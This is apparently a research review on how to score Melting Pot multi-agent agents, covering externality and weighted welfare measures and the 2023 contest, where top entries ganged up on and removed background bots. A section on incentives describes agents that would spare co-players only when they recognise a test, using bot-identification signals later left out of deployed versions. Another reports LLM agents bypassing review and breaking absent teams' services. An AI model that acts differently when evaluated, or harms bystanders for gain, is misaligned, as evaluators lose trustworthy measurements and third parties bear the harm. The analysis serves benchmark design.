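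Outside researchers have most of what they need. The front page of the public code, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, offers a library for evaluating trained agents and a notebook with the 2022 results. It doesn't list which players' returns the library stores, so anyone planning a large evaluation should first check the output of a single episode. A custom script that loops over a scenario's player count will miss the bots, because that count covers only the focal agents. Leibo explained what the count covers when a user, LukasSchaefer (2021), asked the developers in *Melting Pot Testing* how to run the tests.

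In February 2023 the developers added the collective return to the suite's list of permitted observations. If a substrate supplies this figure, subtracting the focal players' rewards gives the bots' total return. That total is enough to measure an externality, but measuring inequality or how the worst-off bot fared requires each bot's own return.

Recording those returns takes almost no extra work, because the bots earn them in episodes that the evaluator runs anyway. Running the reference takes more, since one reference needs 4,080 episodes at the contest's final setting of 51 scenarios with 80 episodes each. During development the organisers required agents to complete four episodes in 15 minutes. At that pace the reference would take at most 255 hours on one machine, and less if several machines split the work. All entries can use the same reference runs if they have the same bots and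 seeds. With 23 teams and one entry per team, a single reference would increase the number of episodes by about 4 per cent, and two by about 9 per cent.

An idle agent needs no training, and the background bots already exist. Training a cooperative reference would take much more compute, since the 2022 baselines needed a billion steps per agent on each substrate. This is another reason to start with the bots.

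### Harm figures in other benchmarks

Some recent benchmarks already report an agent's effects on others as well as its own success. Yan and colleagues rank agents that run companies by their private results and separately list their effects on rivals and the whole market. They also describe Market-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, which reports inequality and market concentration alongside each agent's own results.

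An older approach combined harm and game progress into one figure. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on 25 text adventure games whose code contains labels for good and bad actions. The researchers reported a harmfulness score and the percentage of the game completed, then divided harmfulness by completion to get "relative harmfulness". They did this because agents that get further in a game have more opportunities to do harm.

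The ratio corrects for that, but it also allows success to offset harm. An agent with a harmfulness of 10 that completes half the game has the same ratio as one with a harmfulness of 20 that completes the whole game. In Melting Pot the division would often fail, since focal returns can be zero or negative. The text games also needed people to judge which actions were bad, and crowd workers who were shown scenes by Ammanabrolu and colleagues agreed with the original good-or-bad label only 67 per cent of the time. In Melting Pot, the size of a bot's loss comes from the game, but people still have to decide whether the loss counts as harm.

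### Rankings and incentives

Readers can't always tell from separate figures which agent is better. Suppose agent A has a focal return of 80 and an externality of −2, B has 70 and −15, and C has 90 and −20. A beats B on both measures, but whether A beats C depends on how much a loss to the background players matters. A contest like the one in 2023, which had a prize pool of $10,000, has to choose a winner even when the two measures disagree.

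The organisers can still rank by focal return and publish the externality beside it, as Yan and colleagues do, but competitors have little reason to improve a figure that doesn't affect the ranking. Or the organisers can set a limit in advance and disqualify entries whose externality falls below it. With a limit of −10 in this scenario, A would win. For research, a partial order is often enough. *Beyond the high score* already describes contest entries by profiles of several abilities, and readers can learn from these profiles without knowing who came first.

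If the figure affects the ranking, developers have a reason to game it. The simplest way is to submit an agent that does nothing, since its externality is zero when measured against an idle reference. This is easy to spot because the agent's focal return would usually be zero too. A more subtle agent could take 40 from one bot and give 15 to each of three others. The mean externality would be slightly positive, at 1.25, so only the worst-off bot's result or a measure of inequality would show the harm to the first bot.

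An agent that spares its co-players only when it recognises a test is harder to detect. Held-out bots offer some protection, because developers can't write a rule for each bot in advance. But the winning contest entry in Territory: Rooms identified bots without such rules, by their failure to perform its own team's opening moves. A developer could use the same signal to make agents avoid harming any player from outside their team in Melting Pot, then leave that routine out of the deployed version. Keeping the externality out of the ranking reduces developers' incentive to use such tricks, but also their incentive to build less harmful agents.

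## The case for scoring everyone's return

Including the bots' returns in the score would give developers a direct reason to avoid harming them, because an agent that profited at a bot's expense would lose points for it. Scoring everyone's return comes from research on social dilemmas, where each individual gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do. Researchers in that field usually train a whole group together and judge it by how well the group does.

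### Measures for a whole group

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put together the measures that later researchers adopted. Their game was an early version of Commons Harvest. For $N$ players with total rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_N$, they measured

$$U = R_1 + \cdots + R_N, \qquad E = 1 - G, \qquad S = \frac{t_1 + \cdots + t_N}{N}$$

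- $U$ is the collective return. Perolat and colleagues called it efficiency and divided it by the length of the episode. The total itself wasn't new: Agapiou and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier as earlier work that used it as a training objective.
- $E$ is equality. $G$ is the Gini coefficient of the players' returns, an older measure from economics, so $E$ is 1 when everyone earns the same.
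- $S$ is sustainability, which Perolat and colleagues introduced. Here $t_i$ is the average time step at which player $i$ receives a reward. A player that eats apples at steps 100, 200 and 300 has a $t_i$ of 200, while one that eats at steps 300, 600 and 900 has a $t_i$ of 600.

Sustainability is low when a group strips the orchard early, but it doesn't depend on how much anyone eats. A player that collects a single apple at step 900 has a $t_i$ of 900, so the measure would make a poor score by itself.

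Perolat and colleagues also measured peace, the average number of players not in a "time-out". Any player could tag another with a beam, and the tagged player was then out of the game for 25 steps. Early in training the agents moved almost at random and collected nearly as many apples as they ever would. After about 900 episodes they had learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as at the start. From about episode 1,500 the collective return and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their original levels, but peace kept falling. The agents had learned to tag one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. The collective return alone would have shown the recovery but not the tagging behind it. Perolat and colleagues therefore held that no single number can adequately describe such a group.

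*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that the methods it reviewed for mixed-motive games all treated the collective return as important. It found little consensus on other measures. A few projects had reused sustainability and equality, but most other measures, such as the amount of waste cleared in Clean Up, fitted only one game.

Melting Pot's designers knew this tradition well. Joel Leibo co-wrote the 2017 paper, the review and both Melting Pot reports. When Agapiou and colleagues adjusted the settings of their 2022 baselines, they also used the collective return to judge how well agents played among themselves.

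### A weighted score

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between ignoring the bots and counting them fully. A weight $w$ allows anything in between:

$$V_w = R_{\text{focal}} + w\,R_{\text{bots}}$$

Here $R_{\text{focal}}$ and $R_{\text{bots}}$ are the total rewards of the focal players and the bots. With $w = 0$ the score ranks agents in a scenario exactly as the focal per-capita return does, and with $w = 1$ it is the collective return.

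In the earlier Coins example, a focal agent took 20 coins from a bot that never retaliates. Each stolen coin gives the focal agent 1. The bot loses 2 and also misses the 1 it would have earned by collecting the coin itself, so it ends up 3 worse off. The theft therefore changes the score by

$$\Delta V_w = 1 - 3w$$

which is negative once $w$ exceeds one third. If the bot would never have reached the coin, it loses only 2 and the threshold rises to one half. The next table applies several weights to the three agents from that example.

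| Focal agent | $w = 0$ | $w = 1/3$ | $w = 1/2$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all 40 of its own coins and 20 of the bot's | 60 | 53.3 | 50 | 40 |
| Takes only its own 40 coins | 40 | 53.3 | 60 | 80 |
| Stands still | 0 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 |

Any weight between one third and 1 puts the considerate agent first. It also gives different scores to the thief and the agent that stands still, which the collective return does not do.

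A weight below 1 also avoids the zero-sum objection. When the bots' total is the focal total with the sign reversed, the score becomes $(1 - w)R_{\text{focal}}$. This ranks agents in the same order as the focal return, and rescaling the results to run from 0 to 1 removes the factor $1 - w$. If $w$ is above 1, the ranking reverses and the agent with the lowest focal return scores highest.

### What the weight means

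The weight $w$ sets how much the bots' losses count against the focal players' gains. An evaluator who sets it at one half accepts a loss of up to 2 points for the bots for each point the focal players gain. Even at $w = 1$, an agent can raise its score by harming a bot. If it gains 5 points by making a bot lose 3, its score rises by 2.

In general, an act that gains the focal players $g$ and costs the bots $h$ stops paying when $w$ exceeds $g/h$. Defecting on a cooperator in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma gains 1 and costs 3, so the threshold there is also one third, but other games have other ratios. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates a related figure for several Melting Pot games by letting agents exchange part of their rewards. In Coins, suppose each player keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. Stealing a coin then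 changes the thief's reward by

$$s - 3(1 - s) = 4s - 3$$

so theft pays only if players keep more than three quarters of what they earn. At exactly three quarters, a partner's point is worth one third of one's own, which matches the threshold for $w$. The paper finds that some of the games it examines are genuine social dilemmas and others are not, so a weight that deters theft in Coins has no special standing elsewhere.

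The evaluator must also decide whether to add up totals or averages. Suppose a single visitor among 11 bots gains 1 by reducing one bot's return by 3. With totals, the threshold is one third, as in Coins. If the evaluator adds the two per-capita returns instead, the bots' mean falls by only 3/11, so the visitor's action raises the combined score whenever $w$ is below 11/3. With totals, the penalty for harming one bot is the same in groups of any size.

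One practical advantage is that the weighted score needs no reference policy to rank agents, since a fixed reference would shift every score equally.

Economists would recognise the weight as a charge for social cost. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies economic tools to learning agents, including the Pigouvian tax, which charges an agent for each unit of harm it causes to others. The authority that sets the tax needs enough information to price the harm accurately and the power to collect payment. A Melting Pot evaluator has the power, and the game records the bots' losses in points, but the evaluator must still judge how heavily to weight those losses.

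Ng and colleagues also describe the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a procedure for making a group decision and charging each participant for its effect on the rest. Under a common version of the rule, agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a)$$

where $a$ is the chosen outcome, $b$ ranges over all possible outcomes, and $v_j$ is the value of an outcome to agent $j$. The payment is the difference between the best the others could have done without agent $i$ and what they actually got.

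A similar charge in Coins would deduct from the focal agent's score any drop in the bot's return below 40, which is what the bot earns when the focal agent leaves its coins alone. The bot gets −20 beside the thief, so the charge is 60 and the thief's score falls to 0. The considerate agent is charged nothing and keeps its 40. Subtracting 40 from every score in the $w = 1$ column gives the same results, so a weight below 1 charges agents for less than the full harm they do.

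Economists also use a cap on total harm, with permits that agents can trade. The nearest equivalent in a benchmark is the fixed limit on the externality mentioned earlier. With that limit, the evaluator doesn't have to choose an exchange rate but does need a reference policy.

### Problems with a weighted score

Points aren't always comparable between players. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player gets 2 for eating a ripe berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Suppose a focal player that prefers red eats a green berry that a green-preferring bot was about to eat. The focal player gains 1 and the bot loses 2, so eating the berry raises the score only if the weight on the bot's loss is below one half. If the preferences are swapped, the focal player gains 2 and the bot loses 1, so the threshold is 2. Any weight between one half and 2 therefore penalises the focal player in the first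 case and rewards it in the second for the same act.

Rescaling the scores from 0 to 1 would also take more work, because an exploiter trained on its own reward would no longer mark the top of the range. In SC 5 of Coins, that exploiter takes coins of both colours, which is the wrong policy once $w$ exceeds one third. The organisers would have to train a new exploiter on the weighted score for each scenario, and retrain it if they changed the weight.

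More seriously, an agent can score well by letting greedy bots exploit it. In SC 6 of Coins, the bot collects every coin it can, of either colour. Suppose again that 40 coins of each colour appear, and that the bot takes half of the focal agent's coins whatever the focal agent does. The focal agent can keep to its own colour or take half of the bot's coins in return.

| Focal agent | Focal return | Bot's return | $w = 0$ | $w = 1/2$ | $w = 1$ |
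|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own colour | −20 | 60 | −20 | 10 | 40 |
| Also takes 20 of the bot's coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The focal agent loses 20 by holding back, but holding back still gets the higher score at any weight above one third. The threshold is the same as before because each stolen coin lowers the bot's return by 3 whether or not the bot is a thief. A single weight therefore cannot discourage theft from a generous bot without also discouraging retaliation against a greedy one. Restraint leaves the pair 40 better off in total, which a supporter of the collective return could cite in defense of that score, but the bot gets all of the benefit. A developer who trains for this score may produce agents that do not retaliate when other players steal from them.

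A weighted score also doesn't show who lost. With a weight of one half, an agent that earns 60 while its bot gets −20 scores 50, and so does one that earns 30 while its bot gets 40. Adding up a group's returns can also hide losses within the group. In another experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one of twelve agents could use the tagging beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and earned more than they did. The group's total return would not show any of this. An evaluator who adopts a weighted score therefore still has to publish the returns used to compute it.

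### Training on shared reward

Scoring agents by the collective return is different from training them on it. The score is applied to finished agents, while the training reward shapes what they learn. Developers could use any training method to pursue a high collective score, and agents trained on a shared reward may do badly for reasons unrelated to the merits of the score.

In 2021 Leibo and colleagues trained baseline agents for Melting Pot, including a "prosocial" variant of each of their three main algorithms, in which all the agents shared their rewards during training. Agapiou and colleagues trained prosocial variants again in 2022, and in both years these agents did worse overall than their self-interested counterparts.

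Part of the trouble is that shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions were useful. When seven players share rewards in Clean Up, an apple that one agent eats adds only one seventh of a point to its own reward, mixed in with the shares from everyone else's apples. An agent can also do nothing and still collect its share, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. In some games, defectors could exploit the prosocial agents.

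The exceptions were in games where selfishness does the most damage. In both 2021 and 2022, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play in Clean Up. In 2022, prosocial agents also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. Two of the prosocial algorithms had done badly in Stag Hunt a year earlier, so the pattern seems to depend on the algorithms and test scenarios, both of which had changed. Agapiou and colleagues present their results as a rough guide to standard methods of the time, and the results aren't evidence about what newer methods can do.

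These results aren't evidence against a weighted score, because the evaluators still graded every agent on focal return. If a prosocial agent gave up 5 apples so that the bots could have 20 more, its score fell by 5.

Leibo and colleagues did measure the bots' returns separately, though not in resident mode. On average, the bots earned more when playing with the prosocial variant of each algorithm, except in Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful partners. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, the prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest this was because only some bots found a prosocial partner to exploit.

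A weighted score could therefore reverse the ranking. If the self-interested agents have the higher focal return and the bots earn more beside the prosocial ones, the two types tie at

$$w^* = \frac{R_{\text{focal}}^{\text{self}} - R_{\text{focal}}^{\text{pro}}}{R_{\text{bots}}^{\text{pro}} - R_{\text{bots}}^{\text{self}}}$$

For example, suppose self-interested agents earn 50 and leave the bots with 30, while prosocial agents earn 44 and leave the bots with 45. The prosocial agents score higher if the weight on the bots' return, relative to the agents' own, is above 6/15, or 0.4. Leibo and colleagues rescaled the focal and background returns separately, so finding the actual threshold would require the raw figures.

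### Penalising harmful favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tested whether a penalty for harm changes what agents do. Its benchmark, FavorBench, tests agents that run on large language models. Two agents share a code repository, but each has its own programming task and neither gains from the other's success. One agent needs a change to a file that the other owns, and the rules require it to go through a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. The owner can still make the change without review, which the researchers call a favour.

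Other teams' services also rely on the shared files. These teams are absent and can't object, much like a bot that never retaliates. Every task in the penalty experiment was set up so that the obvious change would break an absent team's service, though a safe alternative existed. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass.

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and each condition had 20 runs of ten trap tasks. The researchers compared a penalty for harmful favours with two kinds of feedback without a penalty. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

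| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 |
| Feedback listing recently edited files after an error | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 |
| Feedback identifying the code that caused the error | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. In one task, an owner without the penalty raised a limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, while with the penalty the owner added a separate setting for the service that needed it. But some owners stopped helping, including one whose original favour had been harmless, and the requesting agents' task completion rate fell by 7 percentage points.

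The reduction in harm is hard to attribute to the penalty alone, because agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about the harm. Feedback without a penalty reduced harm by a similar amount, and the agents did more favours than before. The penalty also applied only to harm, so unlike a weighted score, it gave agents no reason to give up some of their own return to increase others'.

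The experiment used a single model, and models differ widely. In the main tests, which had no penalty, the share of trap-task favours that did harm ranged from almost none for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition. Choudhury and colleagues also gave their agents feedback after each task to use in the next one. Melting Pot's agents don't learn during a test, so a penalty in the score could change their behaviour only by changing how developers train them.

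## Which losses to background players count as harm

Choudhury and colleagues could recognise harm by a broken test. A Melting Pot evaluator can only measure the fall in a background bot's return, which is not always objectionable. A bot may earn less because a focal player robbed it, outplayed it or stopped it from ruining an orchard. The focal return excludes all three losses, and a weighted score deducts for them at the same rate. If the losses are reported separately, readers must judge which ones count as harm, and they need a way to tell them apart.

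### Competition

In a zero-sum game with $m$ focal players and $n$ bots, all the rewards add up to zero. If $\bar{R}$ is the focal mean and $\bar{B}$ the bots' mean, then

$$m\bar{R} + n\bar{B} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E(f, r) = -\frac{m}{n}\left[\bar{R}(f) - \bar{R}(r)\right]$$

The externality is just the focal players' advantage over the reference policy, rescaled and with the sign reversed. In one 2021 scenario, four focal players met four bots that always chose rock in a version of rock, paper, scissors. Leibo and colleagues report average returns of 0.60 for exploiters, 0.06 for V-MPO agents and zero for random agents. With random play as the reference, the externality is −0.60 for the exploiters and −0.06 for the V-MPO agents. The exploiters look ten times as harmful as the V-MPO agents because they were better at choosing paper, which beats rock.

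In such games, the effect on the bots is negative only if the focal players do better than the reference. A focal team that plays worse raises the bots' return, so Leibo and colleagues' description of the effect as "negative by definition" is not strictly correct.

The average is even less helpful when bots play on both sides. In one Capture the Flag scenario, a focal player and three bots face four other bots. Teammates all receive the same reward $F$ and each opponent receives $-F$, so the mean over the seven bots is

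$$\frac{3F - 4F}{7} = -\frac{F}{7}$$

The exploiter averaged 5.7 here, so the bots averaged about −0.8, even though three of them were its teammates and shared its success. V-MPO averaged −4.1, so the bots averaged about +0.6, even though its teammates lost.

Some contests, such as the Predator-Prey games, are not zero-sum. Prey earn 1 for an apple and 18 for an acorn, and predators earn reward by eating prey, which return after 200 steps. A focal predator that spares its prey has failed at its role, so the prey's losses are weak evidence of how it would treat a partner. Its treatment of other predators may be better evidence. Agapiou and colleagues explain that a predator gets no reward for eating another predator but may do so to remove a competitor. An evaluator could therefore report predator and prey losses separately.

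### Protection and punishment

In Commons Harvest: Open, five focal players share the orchard with two bots that over-harvest. The designers suggest that the focal players harvest sustainably and zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch. This is harder in SC 0 than in SC 1 because the bots in SC 0 have learned to dodge the beam.

Zapping costs a bot time, but it may also save apples that the bot can eat later. Suppose that without any defence a bot eats $h$ apples per step until the orchard is bare at step $T_0$. With a successful defence the apples last for the whole episode of $T$ steps. The bot then eats $h'$ apples per step while in play, but spends a fraction $d$ of the episode out of the game. Zapping raises the bot's return if

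$$(1 - d)\,h'T > hT_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < 1 - \frac{hT_0}{h'T}$$

In the early version of the game that Perolat and colleagues studied, the agents emptied the orchard after about 500 steps when they harvested most greedily. If $T_0 = 500$, $T = 1{,}000$, $h = 0.1$ and $h' = 0.08$, the bot gains from the defence as long as it spends less than 37.5 per cent of the episode out of the game. At 25 steps per hit, as in the early version, this means it can take fewer than 15 hits.

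The next table uses these figures for the bots and invented ones for the focal players.

| What the focal players do | Focal per-capita return | Background per-capita return | Change for each bot | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never zap, and the apples run out | 50 | 50 | – | 350 |
| Zap a little, but the apples still run out | 54 | 40 | −10 | 350 |
| Zap a little, and the apples survive | 90 | 64 | +14 | 578 |
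| Zap heavily, and the apples survive | 100 | 32 | −18 | 564 |

The focal return is higher with heavy zapping. The collective return is slightly higher with the milder defence, but a weighted score ranks the milder defence first only if the weight on the bots' return is above 50/64, or about 0.78. The externality shows that heavy zapping leaves the bots worse off than they would be if the orchard were stripped bare, but not that a milder defence would also have saved the apples. To show that, the evaluator needs a mild defender as a second reference. Compared with that reference, heavy zapping lowers each bot's return by 32.

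No published figure shows which row real agents resemble. Both scenarios are in resident mode, which Leibo and colleagues excluded from their background measurements because it has too few bots for a reliable average. The focal returns do suggest that self-interested agents failed to protect the orchard. In the 2021 version, which had 16 players, these agents earned about 16 each, both among themselves and with two greedy bots, while random agents playing among themselves earned 30. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned more than their self-interested counterparts with two greedy bots (24.5) but less with six (13.4), so restraint seems to help only when few others take advantage of it.

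Zapping is harder to defend when the bots don't threaten the resource. In SC 1 of Commons Harvest: Partnership, the bots harvest sustainably if they get into the apple room, yet Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal population does better by keeping them out. Zapping protects the apples themselves in the open orchard, but here it protects only the focal players' share of them. The designers acknowledge a related problem in the Closed version of the game, where a single player can defend a room. Taking turns might produce just as many apples with less inequality, but a fairer distribution would not in itself raise the focal mean.

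Zapping can do more harm in Territory: Open, because a player that is zapped out never returns and its resources become free for others to claim. In the 2021 version of SC 0, the bot claims as much land as it can but rarely uses its beam. Leibo and colleagues advise that the right response is often to zap it early so that the focal players can divide the land among themselves. Suppose the bot would have held 20 resources for 900 steps, each yielding an average reward of 0.01 per step. If it is removed, it loses 180 points. If the eight focal players take over its land, they gain 22.5 points each. The attack therefore raises the focal return and leaves the collective return unchanged, while an externality measure would show the bot's whole loss.

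Punishment can also enforce a convention. In one 2021 scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, a visiting bot keeps planting green berries among residents who prefer red, and the designers recommend zapping it. If the bot is hit twice within 50 steps, it loses 10 points, as much as it would earn from five red berries. But berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. If all 348 plants are red and unripe, about 0.61 berries ripen per step, but only about 0.46 do if the bot turns 48 of the plants green. In the 2021 version, every player, including the bot, earns more from red berries than from green. The punished bot could therefore end up better off if it gains more from the convention than it loses from the penalty and the lost time.

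### Taking what others leave

Whether free riding harms the other players depends on whether they wanted what the free rider took. In SC 0 of Clean Up, where four altruistic bots clean and rarely eat, Agapiou and colleagues state that social welfare is highest if the three focal players only eat, since unpicked apples benefit no one. In the 2021 version of this scenario, exploiters averaged about 723 apples each, or nearly 2,170 among the three.

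This outcome is acceptable under all three views, because the focal players gain apples that the bots would mostly have left uneaten. But if four people cleaned a river all day while three visitors ate nearly all the apples, many observers would call it exploitation.

The background return can't settle the matter because it has so little room to fall. Where returns can't be negative, as in Clean Up,

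$$E(f, r) \geq -\bar{B}(r)$$

If the bots earn 3 apples each when playing with the reference, the externality can't be worse than −3, however much work they do for others. To detect exploitation, an evaluator would have to compare each group's share of the cleaning with its share of the apples. The software already records events such as eating an apple. An uneven division of work wouldn't prove exploitation, though, because these bots clean regardless of what the visitors do.

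In SC 7 of Clean Up, the focal players are more responsible for the bots' cleaning. The five bots start cleaning once enough other players are cleaning, and then keep one another cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal players can safely stop after getting the bots started. If nobody cleaned, the bots would earn almost nothing because there would be too few apples. If the bots spend the episode cleaning, they may also earn almost nothing, because they have too little time to eat. The background return could be the same in both cases, even though in the second the focal players got the bots to clean and ate the resulting apples.

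Free riding does show up in the externality when the bots have rewards to lose. In SC 0 of Externality Mushrooms, one visitor joins four bots that prefer green mushrooms. A green mushroom gives a reward of 2, shared equally among all five players, while a red one gives 1 to whoever eats it. Ignoring regrowth and digestion time, a visitor that eats a red mushroom instead of a green one gains 0.6, and each bot loses 0.4. The bots lose 1.6 in total, so a weighted score penalises the choice if the weight on their loss is above 0.375. The visitor is withholding a benefit that the bots regularly provide to it, not taking anything from them, and the externality includes this loss if the reference policy also eats green.

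### When the background return misses its mark

SC 3 of Territory: Open is an extreme case, in which one focal player shares the map with eight bots that do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues describe it as rational for the focal player to claim a very large share of the land, or even all of it if it has already zapped out its potential competitors. The bots earn nothing whether or not they are removed, so the externality of removing all eight is zero. An evaluator worried about how the agent would treat passive bystanders would learn more from counting the players it removed.

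Bots trained on artificial rewards raise a different problem, because they didn't learn to pursue their in-game return. The bots in SC 0 of Gift Refinements, for example, had an incentive to give tokens away. With each gift, the giver loses a token that it could have exchanged for 1 point. A visitor that stays out of reach may therefore raise the bots' return while depriving them of chances to give, which is what they were trained to do. An evaluator could calculate the externality once with the game's rewards and once with the training rewards. If the two results have opposite signs, as they might here, the evaluator has to choose between them to call the visitor harmful or helpful.

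This problem is smaller in Commons Harvest: Open, where the only artificial reward given to any of the greedy bots was a penalty for zapping. Losing an apple therefore lowers the reward that these bots were trained on.

### Bots as a proxy for people

Neither the collective return nor the externality measures welfare. Nothing in the Melting Pot reports suggests that background players can be better or worse off in a way that matters for its own sake, so their losses matter here only as a proxy for effects on people. The collective return depends on this proxy as much as the externality does, since there is little reason to add a background player's points to a score unless they represent somebody's interests.

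The rules of Coins provide some support, since a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour, whether the player who loses the points is a bot or a person. There is also evidence that people mind these losses. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins in three studies. They trained two selfish agents and two prosocial ones, and made one of each pair clumsy by replacing, on average, half of its actions with others. In the first study, 101 people played three one-minute episodes with each agent. They earned 10 cents per point, so they lost 20 cents each time an agent took a coin of their colour.

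Participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and preferred both of them to either selfish agent. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one. Clumsy selfish agents collect fewer coins, so this one probably took fewer of the participants' coins. The participants' own scores explained much of the variation in their preferences, which suggests that a co-player's return reflects much of what people care about in this game.

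McKee and colleagues found that people's ratings of an agent's warmth and competence predicted their preferences beyond what their scores could explain. In the third study, 301 people each played one episode with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. The ratings predicted this choice better than the scores did. A bot in Coins has no such choice, so it may keep losing coins to an agent that a person would have stopped playing with after one episode.

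These studies don't test the proxy itself, because people occupied the other seat throughout and there are no bot returns to compare with theirs. People may also behave very differently from the bots that are supposed to represent them. Perolat and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people harvested a shared resource in a video game and often preserved it by dividing it into territories. The greedy bots in Commons Harvest: Open are a poor guide to how such a group would fare beside the same agents.

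### Where a reported loss is informative

A bot's loss is most informative in a mixed-motive game where the bot earns a fair amount alongside the reference, does nothing to provoke the focal players and gets nothing in return for its loss. SC 5 of Coins, the prisoner's dilemma scenarios with unconditional cooperators and SC 0 of Externality Mushrooms all meet these conditions. Coins is the best supported of the three because people who played it for money had reason to want the same points as the bot.

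Other scenarios need a further measurement before the loss can be interpreted.

| Scenario type | Further measurement | Result that would suggest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Zapping greedy harvesters | Run the same agents with bots that harvest sustainably | They zap these bots just as often |
| Punishing a bot that breaks a convention | Compare the bot's return with and without the punishment | It loses more than the convention brings it |
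| Eating while altruists clean | Use bots that clean but also eat when apples are plentiful | Their return falls well below what they earn beside the reference |
| Meeting idle bots | Count how many the agents remove | They remove bots that weren't in their way |

Researchers can get these figures from software alone, but they need human participants to test whether the bots are a good proxy for people. An experiment could place the same agents with bots and with paid participants in the same scenario, then check whether the agents that most reduce the bots' rewards also most reduce the people's. Four agents, as in the Coins studies, would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of four agents would match perfectly one time in 24. With the six main algorithms from the 2021 experiments, counting the prosocial variants, the chance falls to one in 720. Researchers could also ask the participants,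 including those whom an agent had zapped for over-harvesting, whether each loss was fair.

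## Whether high scorers harm their co-players in practice

Leaving the bots out of the score would matter less if agents that score well rarely harmed them. The 2021 experiments gave some reason for concern, because self-interested agents had higher focal returns overall than prosocial ones and usually left the bots with less. But those agents were research baselines that nobody had tuned to win. The 2023 contest shows what people build when they compete for the focal return.

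### Competing for the focal return

The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted it, said one of the contest's goals was to study the solutions that current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead to.

Seventy-three teams submitted agents during the development phase, when they had access to 22 practice scenarios and details of the bots. For a further ten days, the organisers scored entries on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios, and teams could adjust their agents in response. The 23 teams that took part in this second phase went on to the final. Each could make up to three submissions, and only its best result counted. According to AIcrowd (2023), the leaderboard showed mean focal returns in both phases, so it gave teams no feedback on the bots' returns.

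The final ranking is a fairly reliable measure of focal return. Trivedi and colleagues report that the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top 12 teams hardly overlap. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* finds the same order with an average that discards the best and worst quarters of the results. But the top two teams ranked highest because of their results on a few substrates, and they did very badly on others.

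### How the bots fared

Trivedi and colleagues found that, among the top 12 teams, those with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The problem was worst among hand-written entries. Videos showed focal agents working together against outsiders. In one example, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then shared the territory. The organisers concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent such behaviour.

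The strength of the relationship is hard to judge because the organisers published the returns as bar charts, without a table of values or a correlation coefficient. With 12 teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Including all 23 teams would lower that threshold to about 0.41, but it might also weaken the pattern, because clumsy agents can reduce the bots' returns too, and more of them probably finished in the lower half of the ranking.

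Even a strong correlation between the two averages wouldn't show that harming co-players raises a team's score. A team could earn its high score in one game and do most of its harm in another, and the winner may be an example. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect red or green resources, which determine whether they defect (red) or cooperate (green) when they confront one another. The winning team, Marlshmallows, programmed its agents to go for red whenever they could see any. That would harm a bot that always cooperates, but it would also provoke grim bots into retaliating. When the organisers estimated the abilities of eight entries, the winner came last in this game. Defecting so readily may well have lost it points, which it made up in other games.

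Other teams saw an advantage in treating the bots differently from their own agents. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, believed that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal players and defect against bots. The team couldn't easily tell the two apart using the game's images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. Team rookie, which combined a trained network with fixed strategies, had the same ideal. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned for its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise one another. The plan failed because the team had confused the codes for red and blue, which it noticed only on the last day.

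The example of these two teams suggests that everyone had the same incentive to exploit the bots and that hand-written rules only made it easier to act on. The same is true of Territory: Rooms, where removal from the game is permanent. All five teams whose methods the appendix describes made their agents aggressive in some way.

| Team | Method | Approach to other players in Territory: Rooms |
|---|---|---|
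| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Attack any bot within reach, and break through walls from step 70 |
| rookie | Trained network with fixed strategies | Identify teammates by their opening moves, then take others' territory |
| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning | Extra training reward of 1 for removing a player and 0.75 for claiming a wall |
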